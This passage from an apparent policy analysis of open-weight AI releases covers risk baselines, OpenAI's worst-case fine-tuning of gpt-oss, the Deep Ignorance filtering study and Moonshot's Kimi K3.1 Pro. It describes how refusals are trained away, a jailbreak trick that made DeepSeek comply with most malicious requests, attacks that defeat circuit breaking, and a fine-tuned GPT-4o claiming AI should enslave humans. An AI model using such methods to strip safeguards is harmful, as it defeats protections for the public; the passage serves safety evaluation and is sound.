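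| 3. Describe the existing defences | Companies use several layers of defence, search their own code and pay people who report flaws | Platforms can take down known images, but the software is everywhere |
| 4. Look for evidence of marginal risk | No known case of attackers using open models this way | Many real cases; non-experts can use a model that somebody else has fine-tuned on a particular person |
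| 5. Judge how easily society can defend itself | Defenders can use the models too, and have better access to their own systems | The models run on a phone or laptop, so only the distribution of images and specialised models is open to attack |
| 6. State uncertainties and assumptions | Defenders will keep having better tools, and will invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public, even if later ones are safer |
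| Marginal risk in early 2024 | Low | Considerable |

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to check seven earlier studies, each about a different misuse of open models, including phishing, disinformation and biological weapons. Six of the seven had incomplete analyses. A typical gap was showing that a model could do something harmful without comparing it with what people could already do. For example, a language model can give accurate information about pathogens that cause pandemics, but so can the internet, and two experiments at the time found that access to a language model made no significant difference. Kapoor and colleagues added that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. The studies' failure to demonstrate an added danger does not show that there was none.

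The judgement about images has held up well. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. The judgement about software flaws relied on defenders staying ahead, which looks less secure now that GLM-5.3 has turned Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the fixes. The answer was reasonable in 2024, but an analyst repeating the six steps today would have to revisit the fourth and fifth.

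The method also has limits that its designers pointed out. It covers only known kinds of misuse. It does not weigh a model's benefits against its risks or consider the downsides of withholding the model, so it cannot determine whether a developer should publish.

### Twenty small increases

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* raises a more serious problem with measuring each model against what is already available. Successive releases can each add an acceptable amount of risk, and the total can still become very large.

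In an example with invented numbers, the yearly chance of some disaster is 1% before anyone publishes an open-weight model. Developers then publish twenty models, each of which multiplies the chance by 1.1, so after *n* releases it is 1% × 1.1ⁿ. The government forbids any release that adds more than one percentage point to the chance.

| Release (all numbers invented) | Yearly chance of disaster | Added since the previous release | Added since the start |
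|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00% | – | – |
| 1st | 1.10% | 0.10 points | 0.10 points |
| 7th | 1.95% | 0.18 points | 0.95 points |
| 8th | 2.14% | 0.19 points | 1.14 points |
| 14th | 3.80% | 0.35 points | 2.80 points |
| 20th | 6.73% | 0.61 points | 5.73 points |

If officials compare each model with the one before, they approve all twenty, because even the last adds only 0.61 percentage points to the risk. By then, however, the expected frequency of such disasters has risen from one a century to one every fifteen years. If officials compare each model with the situation at the start, they stop at the eighth.

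*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls the fixed starting point a pre-AI baseline, and the moving one, which includes the riskiest models already available, a post-AI baseline. Developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which they use. According to GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a few companies' policies let them weaken their safeguards if a competitor has released a similarly capable model with weaker ones, so a single careless company could lower the standard for others. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it a "slippery slope" to judge open-weight releases only against earlier ones.

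The NTIA used a post-AI baseline, since it made its comparison with already published models, but it added that the existence of unsafe models did not make it wise to release another. SB 1047 came closer to a fixed baseline. The bill did not hold developers responsible for harm from information that an ordinary person could easily find elsewhere, but it did not let them use the existence of other very large models as an excuse.

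Defenders of the moving baseline have a good reply for a single developer. A developer who withholds the twentieth model prevents 0.61 points of risk, not 5.73, because the other nineteen are already on people's computers. If a competitor is about to publish an equivalent, withholding it prevents nothing. GovAI notes that marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. This matters more over time, as it becomes harder to say what the world would be like without any of the models.

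They can also point out that the example leaves out defence. If society cuts the risk by a tenth after every release, by patching software faster or screening DNA orders, the chance after twenty releases is about 0.8%, slightly lower than at the start. Kapoor and colleagues included defence in their fifth step for a similar reason. But defences do not automatically improve whenever somebody publishes a model, which is a reason to measure them rather than assume the total risk is under control.

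The reply is much weaker for a government, because its rule covers all twenty developers and can therefore affect the whole 5.73 points. A government needs a fixed baseline even if each developer also reports the marginal risk of its own model. Tse and colleagues, some of whom work for an open-weight developer, accept that small risks accumulate, and want developers to review periodically whether the total has become large enough to change the threshold for release. It would be better for someone other than the developers to add up the risks, because each developer can truthfully say that its own contribution was small.

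### What outsiders learn from weights

The benefits of open weights for research are easier to document than these risks. Outsiders see only the text that a closed model produces. With the weights, they can also study how a model's internal calculations lead to its answers, which is called interpretability research. In April 2025 Goodfire, a company that specialises in this, trained a second network to break down the internal activity of DeepSeek's R1 into recognisable patterns. Its researchers found patterns connected with particular steps in reasoning, such as going back after a mistake, and could change how R1 reasoned by strengthening or weakening them. Outsiders could not have done this on an equally capable closed model.

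Open weights also help scientists check each other's results. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then began giving malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, for example that AI should enslave humans. *Nature* published the work in January 2026. Betley's team didn't need GPT-4o's weights to discover this, because OpenAI sells a fine-tuning service. But they also tested open-weight models, and other researchers, including Edward Turner and Anna Soligo, soon reproduced the effect in several open-weight families, including Llama, and in a model with only half a billion weights. With access to the inside of a model, which they needed to explain the effect, these researchers also found a pattern of internal activity that accompanied the bad behaviour, and could reduce the behaviour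 by suppressing that pattern.

Independent audits are the third use, and some have found weaknesses in open models. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation published tests of several DeepSeek models. When testers used a common trick for getting round refusals, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models also tested. In the same year Ann-Kathrin Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, a non-profit research group, removed the safeguards from Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models of many sizes and measured the dangerous abilities this unlocked. The difference between the versions with and without safeguards grew with the size of the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should estimate this difference before deciding how large a model to train.

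Researchers need the training data as well as the weights to find out where a model's biases came from or whether it was trained on the questions in a test, as Kapoor and colleagues point out. Publishing the weights makes an audit possible, but someone still has to do it, and most uploaded models will never be audited.

### What structured access could supply

A developer could provide much of this without publishing anything, by letting vetted researchers run experiments on weights that stay on its own computers. The researchers could read the model's internal activity, fine-tune it and switch off its filters. Unlike in Meta's original scheme, nobody would receive a copy that could leak. The two senators suggested roughly this to Meta in 2023, and it resembles the secure environments that Bloomfield and colleagues want for pathogen data. Tse and colleagues think that such arrangements preserve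 many of the benefits of openness.

They would have to be much more generous than the services companies usually sell. Closed developers regularly retire old models, and then nobody outside the company can repeat an experiment on them. Safety filters also interfere with legitimate work. Kapoor and colleagues cite researchers who were simulating how people behave online and needed a model that would produce toxic comments. A company that wanted to replace open weights for science would have to keep old versions running for years and allow some experiments that look like misuse.

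A research access program would also have to admit critics. If the company chooses the researchers, it can turn away the people most likely to embarrass it, which was Kantrowitz's complaint about secrecy. An independent body could choose them instead, but a few dozen approved teams would still try fewer things than the thousands of people who can download a model like Llama.

Structured access does little for people who want weights for reasons other than research, such as privacy or the lack of a reliable internet connection. A company that wants to adapt a model to a small language can sometimes use a fine-tuning service, but it still depends on the seller's prices and plans. Open weights lower the cost of entering the market for AI products, although Kapoor and colleagues think they are unlikely to reduce the dominance of the few companies that supply chips and computing power. The value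 of these benefits is uncertain. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effects of open-weight models and had to infer them from research on open-source software and open science.

### The NTIA's judgement after two years

The NTIA's finding was fair given the evidence in July 2024, but the agency cautioned that its report offered little insight into future models. For example, it judged that no model gave people more help with weapons than the internet did. In May 2025, Anthropic put stricter protections on Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help a novice make such weapons. Casper and colleagues note that other developers of closed models have also reported models approaching critical levels of risk. By the NTIA's own reasoning, these reports were an early warning about open-weight models.

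The lag between closed models and open ones has shortened since the inquiry. The NTIA expected open models to match closed ones "within months or years", and Epoch AI estimated in 2024, in a figure cited by Özcan and colleagues, that this took 5 to 22 months depending on the task. By early 2026 the average was about four months. The NTIA's inquiry took nine months from the executive order to the report, and the report itself changed no rules. A government moving at that speed today would finish studying a new ability well after people had begun downloading open-weight models that had it.

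The government also never built most of the monitoring programme. President Trump rescinded Biden's order in January 2025, and that July Özcan and colleagues found no enforceable American rules specifically for open-weight models. The government still gathered some evidence, such as by testing DeepSeek's models, but without agreeing thresholds in advance or preparing responses. Developers have not reliably made up for the missing monitoring. OpenAI tested how dangerous it could make its gpt-oss models before releasing them, but Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without publishing any assessment against its own safety framework.

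Restricting open weights has also become less practical. In 2024 the most important open-weight developer was an American company that Congress could regulate. Many of the leading developers are now Chinese, and the debate in Washington in 2026 has been about banning their models. This strengthens the NTIA's point that American restrictions would achieve little alone. The rest of the agency's advice is still in doubt, because it recommended leaving weights unrestricted while the government monitored for danger, and the government has done only part of that monitoring.

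## OpenAI's gpt-oss: testing the worst case before release

Until 2025, developers mostly tested open-weight models the way they tested closed ones. For example, Meta reported how often Llama 3 refused dangerous requests, and Google did the same for its Gemma models. Refusal rates help developers judge the risk from people who use a model unmodified. But anyone with the weights can train the refusals away, and a more ambitious person can then teach the model harmful skills. Developers should therefore worry most about the versions that other people could make after release.

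OpenAI faced this problem when it prepared gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 (Fortune, 2025). Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2025 that the model needed more safety tests, according to Heise's *OpenAI publishes new open models*. The company published two sizes on 5 August. The larger, gpt-oss-120b, has about 117 billion weights and runs on a single data-centre chip. OpenAI's intended users included governments and institutions whose data cannot leave the country.

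In the meantime, OpenAI's staff had fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, to simulate what an attacker might do. They measured the results and did not release the altered versions.

### Two questions before release

Under the Preparedness Framework, its policy for severe risks, OpenAI tracks three kinds of model ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model is "High" in one of these if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm. In biology, that means giving novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get elsewhere, in making a known biological threat. OpenAI can still offer a High model as a closed service with extra safeguards, as it had just done with ChatGPT Agent in July. But if it releases the weights, anyone who runs the model can leave those safeguards out.

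The ordinary gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in any category. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company then asked whether an attacker could fine-tune the model to High in biology and chemistry or in cybersecurity, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. OpenAI answered no to both. It did not fine-tune the model for self-improvement because it thought the model was far from High in that category and that a little more training would not change this.

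### What the fine-tuning achieved

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), all at OpenAI, imagined an attacker with strong technical skills, relevant data and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. They deliberately describe the experiments only in general terms.

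The team rewarded the model for complying with dangerous requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it noticeably less capable. For biology, they also trained it on specialist material and on using a web browser. They then compared it with human experts and with OpenAI o3, a closed model that the company had judged below High.

| Biology test | What the model has to do | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 |
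|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-form questions | Write answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Above | Below |
| Tacit knowledge | Choose answers that people usually learn from colleagues or in the laboratory | 80% (the experts' most common answers) | Below | One point above |
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure | 54% | Below | Below |
| TroubleshootingBench | Find mistakes in procedures that experts used themselves and that are not online | 36.4% | Below | Below |

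SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four more tests. On average, the fine-tuned model did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight model DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with the open models Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. The fine-tuned gpt-oss was generally the most capable of the four, though on most tests another open model came close. The exception was TroubleshootingBench, where gpt-oss was clearly ahead even before the extra training. Wallace and colleagues probably overstated gpt-oss's lead, because they did not fine-tune the competitors.

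In cybersecurity, fine-tuning hardly helped. The team trained the model on 264 competition puzzles, in which contestants break into a deliberately flawed program to find a hidden piece of text. It then tested the model on harder puzzles written for professionals. The model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the ordinary gpt-oss was within the margin of error. In five simulated networks, no model completed an attack without hints.

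Part of the explanation is that the ordinary model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Most of its failures also had little to do with hacking. It wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. This makes the cybersecurity result fairly convincing, because the model lacked general skills that extra training in hacking did not supply. The biology result is less clear-cut, and depends more on exactly where the threshold for danger lies.

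### How close was High?

The fine-tuned model performed about as well as o3, which is reassuring only if o3 was comfortably below the High threshold, and there is some reason to doubt that. In OpenAI's four earlier biology tests, o3 beat the expert baseline on all except ProtocolQA. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models and reviewed OpenAI's method, therefore described o3 as close to the threshold. The new TroubleshootingBench strengthens OpenAI's case only somewhat, by adding a second test on which o3 fell short of experts.

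METR asked OpenAI to publish clear criteria for High, such as which expert scores a model would have to exceed. OpenAI replied that it uses a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models and safeguards. When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, meaning it had set them in advance. It did not disclose the thresholds, its reasons for them or how it had registered them.

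This matters because competitors' releases cannot change the threshold. OpenAI also judged marginal risk by comparing gpt-oss with other open models, and that comparison changed during testing. SecureBio had compared gpt-oss with R1-0528, then the most capable open model available. Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking came out afterwards, and OpenAI cited them as confirmation that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the state of the art. If OpenAI had finished a month earlier with an identical model, the comparison would have looked worse.

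Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel make this complaint about a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, but OpenAI had partly anticipated it. Wallace and colleagues warn that developers should consider absolute as well as marginal risk, because small increases add up. This is the right principle, and OpenAI applies it through its High threshold. But outsiders cannot tell how far below the threshold the model was, because they have not seen where OpenAI set it.

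### Who checked the work

OpenAI's own Safety Advisory Group accepted the results. The company also consulted METR, SecureBio and the computer scientist Daniel Kang, who together made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

Their advice improved the test. For instance, OpenAI added training material on finding errors in laboratory procedures, the skill where the model was furthest behind experts. It rejected a suggestion to drop ProtocolQA from its criteria, arguing that the test measured something the others missed. That seems sensible, since ProtocolQA was the only earlier biology test on which o3 had not beaten the experts.

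However, METR's review was narrow and covered only the study's method. OpenAI asked only for recommendations that its staff could carry out within 14 working days, and did not ask METR whether to publish the weights. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its public account of the review. At OpenAI's request, METR removed a reference to differences between a draft of the study and the final version, though METR says its conclusions did not change.

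Özcan and colleagues therefore object that OpenAI released the model without external oversight. OpenAI had a clear conflict of interest, since it wanted to publish the model and also chose the tests, set the passing threshold and judged the results. This is normal in the industry. Developers measure safety privately, against their own standards, and don't have to publish the results, as the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point complains. A US executive order of June 2026 directed agencies to set up a voluntary review of models before release.

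Zero-knowledge proofs might help a little. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review article, suggests using this cryptographic method, which would let a developer prove that a private model got a stated score without revealing its weights. OpenAI could use such proofs to show what its fine-tuned versions scored, but not that it had tried hard to make them dangerous, which a sceptic would most want to know.

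Open weights allow another check, though only after release. OpenAI withheld its altered models and the details of their training to avoid instructing attackers, but anyone with enough money and expertise can fine-tune the published gpt-oss and see whether it becomes more capable than OpenAI's altered models.

### Attackers with more time and better tools

A downloaded model stays the same while the tools around it improve. Wallace and colleagues ran gpt-oss with fairly simple software, and they cite earlier work in which systems that divide a task among several agents did better. Their training sets were small and contained no real, previously unknown software flaws. They had also filtered some hazardous biology out of the model's original training data, and they acknowledge that putting it back might help an attacker more than their fine-tuning did.

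OpenAI's defence is that it used its own best training methods, which few attackers could match. It also tried several other ways to improve the hacking results, such as letting the model choose the best of several possible next steps, but none added more than four percentage points. This is good evidence about attackers in 2025 but weaker evidence about attackers in 2028, who may be able to buy better methods cheaply or generate training material with a much stronger model.

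Those attackers would probably not use gpt-oss, though, because it would be easier to start from a better open-weight model if one is available by then. The danger gpt-oss adds therefore shrinks as newer open-weight models overtake it. An old model's worst case is most worrying if developers stop publishing better ones.

Tests can also miss a danger entirely. OpenAI fine-tuned the model for two kinds of harm, leaving out others such as fraud and harassment. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have effects nobody measured. Most of the biology tests measure harmless laboratory knowledge as a proxy for harmful knowledge. A model's score alone also does not show how much the model helps a person.

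Later research gives some reason for concern on this last point. In a March 2026 study by Scale AI, SecureBio and two universities, novices who had help from several leading models, including o3, answered biosecurity questions about four times as accurately as novices who had only internet search. This does not show that o3 belonged above the High threshold, since some of the other models were stronger and answering questions is much easier than growing a virus. But how much novices improve is more relevant to the threshold than a model's own exam results.

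### Which attacker?

The March study appears in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project by Zhang (2026). Zhang argues that a test result means little unless the developer says which attacker it has in mind. Zhang read the safety policies of twelve leading developers. Magic, which builds coding models, described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing power. Others referred to "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without explaining the terms, and Cohere, NAVER, Nvidia and xAI described no attacker.

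Zhang proposes that developers specify six things before they run any tests:

- technical sophistication
- prior knowledge of the field, such as virology
- the size and organisation of the group
- equipment and other infrastructure
- money
- time

The model for this is medicine, where researchers register a plan before a trial so that they cannot adjust it to suit the results.

OpenAI counted a puzzle in its hacking tests as solved if the model succeeded at least once in 12 attempts. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts to solve three quarters of the professional puzzles. Somebody searching public code for flaws on a private computer can make that many attempts, but somebody trying to break into a bank unnoticed cannot. A single score doesn't show how much more useful the model is to the first person than to the second.

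OpenAI described its attacker better than most, specifying skills, data and budget but not time. The description still doesn't fit the threshold well, because the threshold concerns novices in biology and the imagined attacker runs a training operation worth millions. With open weights, these can be different people, since novices can download a model that a skilled team has altered. METR pointed out that this could also happen without malicious intent, a case OpenAI had not asked it to consider. A biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own research and then publish the result.

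Profiles would not make the tests conclusive, because their writers would still have to guess about people who have not acted yet. A developer could also choose a weak opponent to get a favorable result, but if the profile is public, others can at least see that and object.

### Who has done it since

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* recommends that developers measure a model's performance after hostile fine-tuning before any release. The clearest example since gpt-oss is from Thinking Machines, an American company founded by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. It published Inkling, with 975 billion weights, on 15 July 2026. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights of a smaller version until it had finished testing. Those weights followed on 30 July, according to Thinking Machines'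 *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026).

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* credits OpenAI with the framework for this kind of test, but the two companies' tests differed somewhat.

| | gpt-oss-120b | Inkling |
|---|---|---|
| Trained to stop refusing | Yes | Yes |
| Trained further in dangerous fields | Yes, in biology and hacking | Not reported |
| Outsiders' role | Three reviewed the method; one of them also tested the model | Four tested the model |
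| Basis for release | Below an internal threshold, and little beyond other open models | Little beyond other open models |
| Published results on dangerous skills | Scores for each test | Conclusions only |

Inkling's outside testers covered more risks than OpenAI's did, including deception by the model and conversations with suicidal users. Otherwise its test was milder than OpenAI's, because Thinking Machines removed the model's refusals, which shows what the model already knows but not what someone could teach it. Thinking Machines also relied more heavily on the moving baseline, since its main argument was that models at least as strong were already available to download. It accepts that this is not enough in general to justify a release, and plans to publish conditions under which it would stop one.

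Several of the most important developers have done less. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations, according to Özcan and colleagues. Zhang found that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, had said little publicly about which attackers they worry about. These developers may have run tests privately, but outsiders cannot judge those tests.

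Outsiders sometimes do the testing that developers have not. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 that found the model a few months behind the best closed models in ability and much further behind in safety. Government agencies have tested Kimi K3. These tests help people decide whether to use a model or how to defend against it, but tests done after release can't inform the decision to publish the weights.

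### An old result

Even if OpenAI was right about gpt-oss, its finding does not apply to the open-weight models of late 2026, which are far more capable. The scores below are from OpenAI's model card and Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026). The two companies tested under somewhat different conditions, so small gaps between scores mean little.

| Model | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) | Very hard expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam, no tools) | Repairing real software (SWE-bench Verified) |
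|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 80.1% | 14.9% | 62.4% |
| Inkling | 87.2% | 29.7% | 77.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 88.8% | 35.9% | 80.6% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.5% | 40.1% | 80.0% |

The other three models in the table were available by mid-July 2026, and developers have published stronger ones since. Hacking ability has improved more than one would expect from these general scores. The fine-tuned gpt-oss could not complete one attack on a simulated network unaided, whereas GLM-5.3 has used fixes for Firefox to build working attacks.

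The closed models used for comparison have also advanced. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced the company's first model at the "Critical" level in cybersecurity, the level above High. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind in hacking, a developer could be deciding in spring 2027 whether to publish the weights of a comparable model.

Wallace and colleagues expected something like this. They wrote that if progress continued at a similar pace, even small open models might reach High, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods, such as weights that resist harmful training, and better defences in society. A developer can use worst-case testing to find out that a model is too dangerous to publish, but the testing doesn't make the model safer.

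## Removing dangerous knowledge before training: Deep Ignorance and Kimi K3.1 Pro

If tests show that a model is too dangerous to publish, its developer can try to make it safer. Most developers train the finished model to refuse dangerous requests, but attackers can easily reverse this training. Developers can instead remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. Evo 2's developers removed the genomes of human viruses. Such filtering is harder for language models, because the relevant facts are scattered across hundreds of millions of ordinary documents.

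Researchers tested this kind of filtering for biology on small models in 2025, and the Chinese company Moonshot AI used it for hacking on a very large model in 2026. It worked much better for biology.

### Why later safeguards are shallow

A language model learns most of what it knows in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Refusal training is a shorter, later stage that changes the weights only enough to produce the desired answers, so a model can learn to refuse a dangerous question without losing the knowledge needed to answer it. Samyak Jain and colleagues, who studied this in 2023, called the result a "wrapper" around abilities that remain mostly intact. To recover those abilities, an attacker only has to remove the wrapper with further training.

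The difference is like that between someone who has promised not to speak French and someone who never learned it. The first can speak it without effort, but the second would need lessons and textbooks.

Researchers have tried to make safeguards added after a model's initial training harder to undo. In unlearning, they train a finished model to forget a topic. In tamper-resistant training, they simulate an attacker's fine-tuning and adjust the weights so that it fails. Neither worked well. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) summarizes earlier tests in which attackers could consistently undo the existing techniques within several hundred steps of fine-tuning, where each step is one adjustment of the weights. TAR, a prominent tamper-resistant method, also took a lot of computing power and made models less fluent.

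### How the filter worked

O'Brien's team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a non-profit that builds open models. They trained several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on filtered text, so they could attribute any difference to the filter. Each model had 6.9 billion weights, about a seventeenth as many as gpt-oss-120b, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

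The full filter had three steps:

1. The team took 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological threats and had Llama 3.3 list their key terms.
2. A simple program searched every training document for these terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training set.
3. A small language model, which the team had trained partly on documents labelled by experts, read the remaining 8% and discarded those it judged too close to the dangerous topics.

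Because the keyword search is so cheap, the third step used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

Deep Ignorance compared a strong filter with a weak one. The strong filter skipped the third step and discarded every document with two or more of the terms, which came to 8.42% of documents in the main stage of training and 9.36% in a short final stage with more scientific text. The weak filter did the same in the main stage but added the third step in the final stage, where it discarded only 4.96%, so the small model used in that step kept nearly half of the documents the keyword search flagged. The list included words as ordinary as "pathogen", so the strong filter must have removed a lot of harmless science.

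### What the filtered models knew

The team tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam about knowledge that is harmless in itself but close to what a weapon-maker would need. One sample question asks which mutations kept appearing when H5N1 spread through the air in a mammal, which is the kind of detail the US biosecurity board wanted to keep out of print in 2011. The team did not test whether the models could help make a weapon.

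A model can score 46% on the exam by always picking the longest of the four answers, while random guessing would score 25%. The team therefore made two stricter versions. In one, they removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In the other, they measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately, without showing it the options side by side.

On this last version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice version, they scored lower than the unfiltered model, but one of the later safeguards lowered scores slightly more than filtering did. Outside biology, O'Brien and colleagues found no noticeable loss on tests of school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension.

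### Filtering against circuit breaking

The rival safeguard was circuit breaking, one of the strongest unlearning methods at the time. Researchers train the finished model so that text on a dangerous topic produces internal activity unrelated to what it produced before, while activity on other topics stays the same. The model still processes the question but can no longer use its knowledge of the topic. The team also tried a version trained to withstand deliberate disturbances of its internal activity, which performed about as well overall as the standard version.

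They then attacked both kinds of model.

| Attack | Filtered model | Model with circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Put 16 solved examples in the prompt | Weaker | Stronger |
| Add machine-generated text designed to break the safeguard | Stronger on average | Weaker |
| Manipulate the model's internal activity | Stronger on one version of the exam | Stronger on the other |
| Fine-tune on papers about the dangerous topics | Held for about 10,000 steps | Gave way more than ten times sooner |
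| Fine-tune on Wikipedia articles | Held | Gave way quickly |
| Supply a passage that contains the answer | Failed | Held |
| Supply the passage and also fine-tune | Failed | Failed |

The Wikipedia result is the best evidence that circuit breaking hides knowledge without removing it, because the model could hardly have learned the missing virology from general encyclopedia articles.

Combining the two methods gave better protection against solved examples and manipulation than either did alone. Teaching the model falsehoods was less successful. The team had another model rewrite the dangerous documents with wrong facts and mixed these into the training text. They expected a misinformed model to be even harder to teach the correct facts than an ignorant one, but the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspected that the documents had made the models familiar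 enough with biology to guess better.

### How much is 10,000 steps?

The hostile fine-tuning trained the filtered models on the 24,453 documents twice, for a total of 305 million tokens. This took about 17 hours on two data-centre chips, which would cost roughly $100 to rent at ordinary prices. O'Brien and colleagues admit that this is not much. Anyone who can run a hundred fine-tuning steps can probably run many thousands.

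The Deep Ignorance team put more hope in the shortage of good training material. The WMDP exams and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the team thought genuinely dangerous material would be harder to put together. This is only partly convincing. Most of the cost of an exam is in writing questions, which an attacker does not need. The documents the filter removed are also still on the web. The team did not publish their collection of removed documents, but they published the filtering code, and the web text they filtered is public.

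The argument is stronger for facts that were never on the web, such as unpublished laboratory measurements. Controls on new pathogen data would help in these cases.

### Information supplied at the time of use

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The team wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer easily with the summary of a particular scientific paper, but not without it. Given the summaries, the filtered models did about as well as unfiltered ones. Many AI systems now search the web, so the user doesn't have to find the paper.

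O'Brien and colleagues reply that if a search tool can find the information, the user could have found it too, so the model adds little. But in the March 2026 study, novices did far better with leading models than with internet search alone. Having a model explain and connect information seems to help a lot, even when the information is public. Those models were far more capable than the ones in *Deep Ignorance*, and nobody knows how much they would still help if their training data had been filtered.

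The same weakness can be useful in a closed model, because the developer could train the model without the dangerous material and attach a database of it only for trusted users. With open weights, anyone can attach such a database.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026 and published the weights in early November. The model has 2.8 trillion weights, about 400 times as many as the *Deep Ignorance* models. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as a version of Kimi K3 with much more training after pretraining, including reinforcement learning on tasks from hundreds of fields.

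During this training, the model became steadily better at exploiting software flaws. Maier (2026) writes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot traced the improvement to writing about security in the general text used midway through training and to security exercises among the reinforcement learning tasks. For the public release, the company removed both and kept the general coding tasks.

This is a weaker measure than the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot withheld further lessons and practice in hacking, but K3 had already finished pretraining, so K3.1 Pro started with whatever K3 had learned about hacking.

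Moonshot measured the effect with its own test. The model receives the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. To pass, it has three attempts to make the program run code that the model chooses, with the program's usual protections on. Moonshot also tested a version trained without the removals. The scores below come from Maier, Constantin's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) and IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*.

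| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removals | 90.5% |

### What 9.5 points are worth

Without the removals, the new training would have raised the score by 57.2 points over K3. The removals reduced that gain by 9.5 points, or about a sixth. The released model still scores more than twice as high as K3.

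Even the 9.5-point difference is uncertain. All five scores are whole multiples of 1/21 (7/21, 12/21, 17/21, 18/21 and 19/21), so the test probably has only 21 tasks. If so, the model completed two fewer tasks without the data, and chance could easily produce a difference that small.

The test could also understate the effect. A model that solves 19 of 21 tasks is near the top of the scale, so a harder test might separate the two versions more clearly. ExploitGym would be a good candidate, since IT之家 lists the released model at 20.7% on it.

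Moonshot defends the release by saying that it does not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and that K3.1 Pro is behind closed models that have been public for at least three months, according to The Indian Express. The scores that IT之家 lists on ExploitBench, another hacking test, support this: 74.7 for K3.1 Pro, 91 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 100 for GPT-6 Astra. But Colville points out in *Closing in on Mythos 5* that K3.1 Pro is only a few points below Anthropic's restricted Mythos 5 model on one important benchmark.

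However, a model that solved two more tasks would probably also have ranked behind GPT-6 Astra, so Moonshot could have met this standard without removing anything. The removals mattered more for the ranking of open-weight models. On Moonshot's test, they moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it, though by a single task if the test has 21 tasks.

The standard also permits a more dangerous open model each time closed models improve, and it doesn't account for OpenAI's ability to block a customer who misuses GPT-6 Astra.

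Moonshot deserves credit for publishing the comparison. Most developers that filter their training data say little about what they removed or whether it worked, and Maier suggests asking all of them for the same figures, with and without filtering. A third figure, for the released model after fine-tuning on hacking, would also help. Few people could fine-tune it at home, since the weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 when compressed, but a government or a well-funded criminal group could rent the machines to do it.

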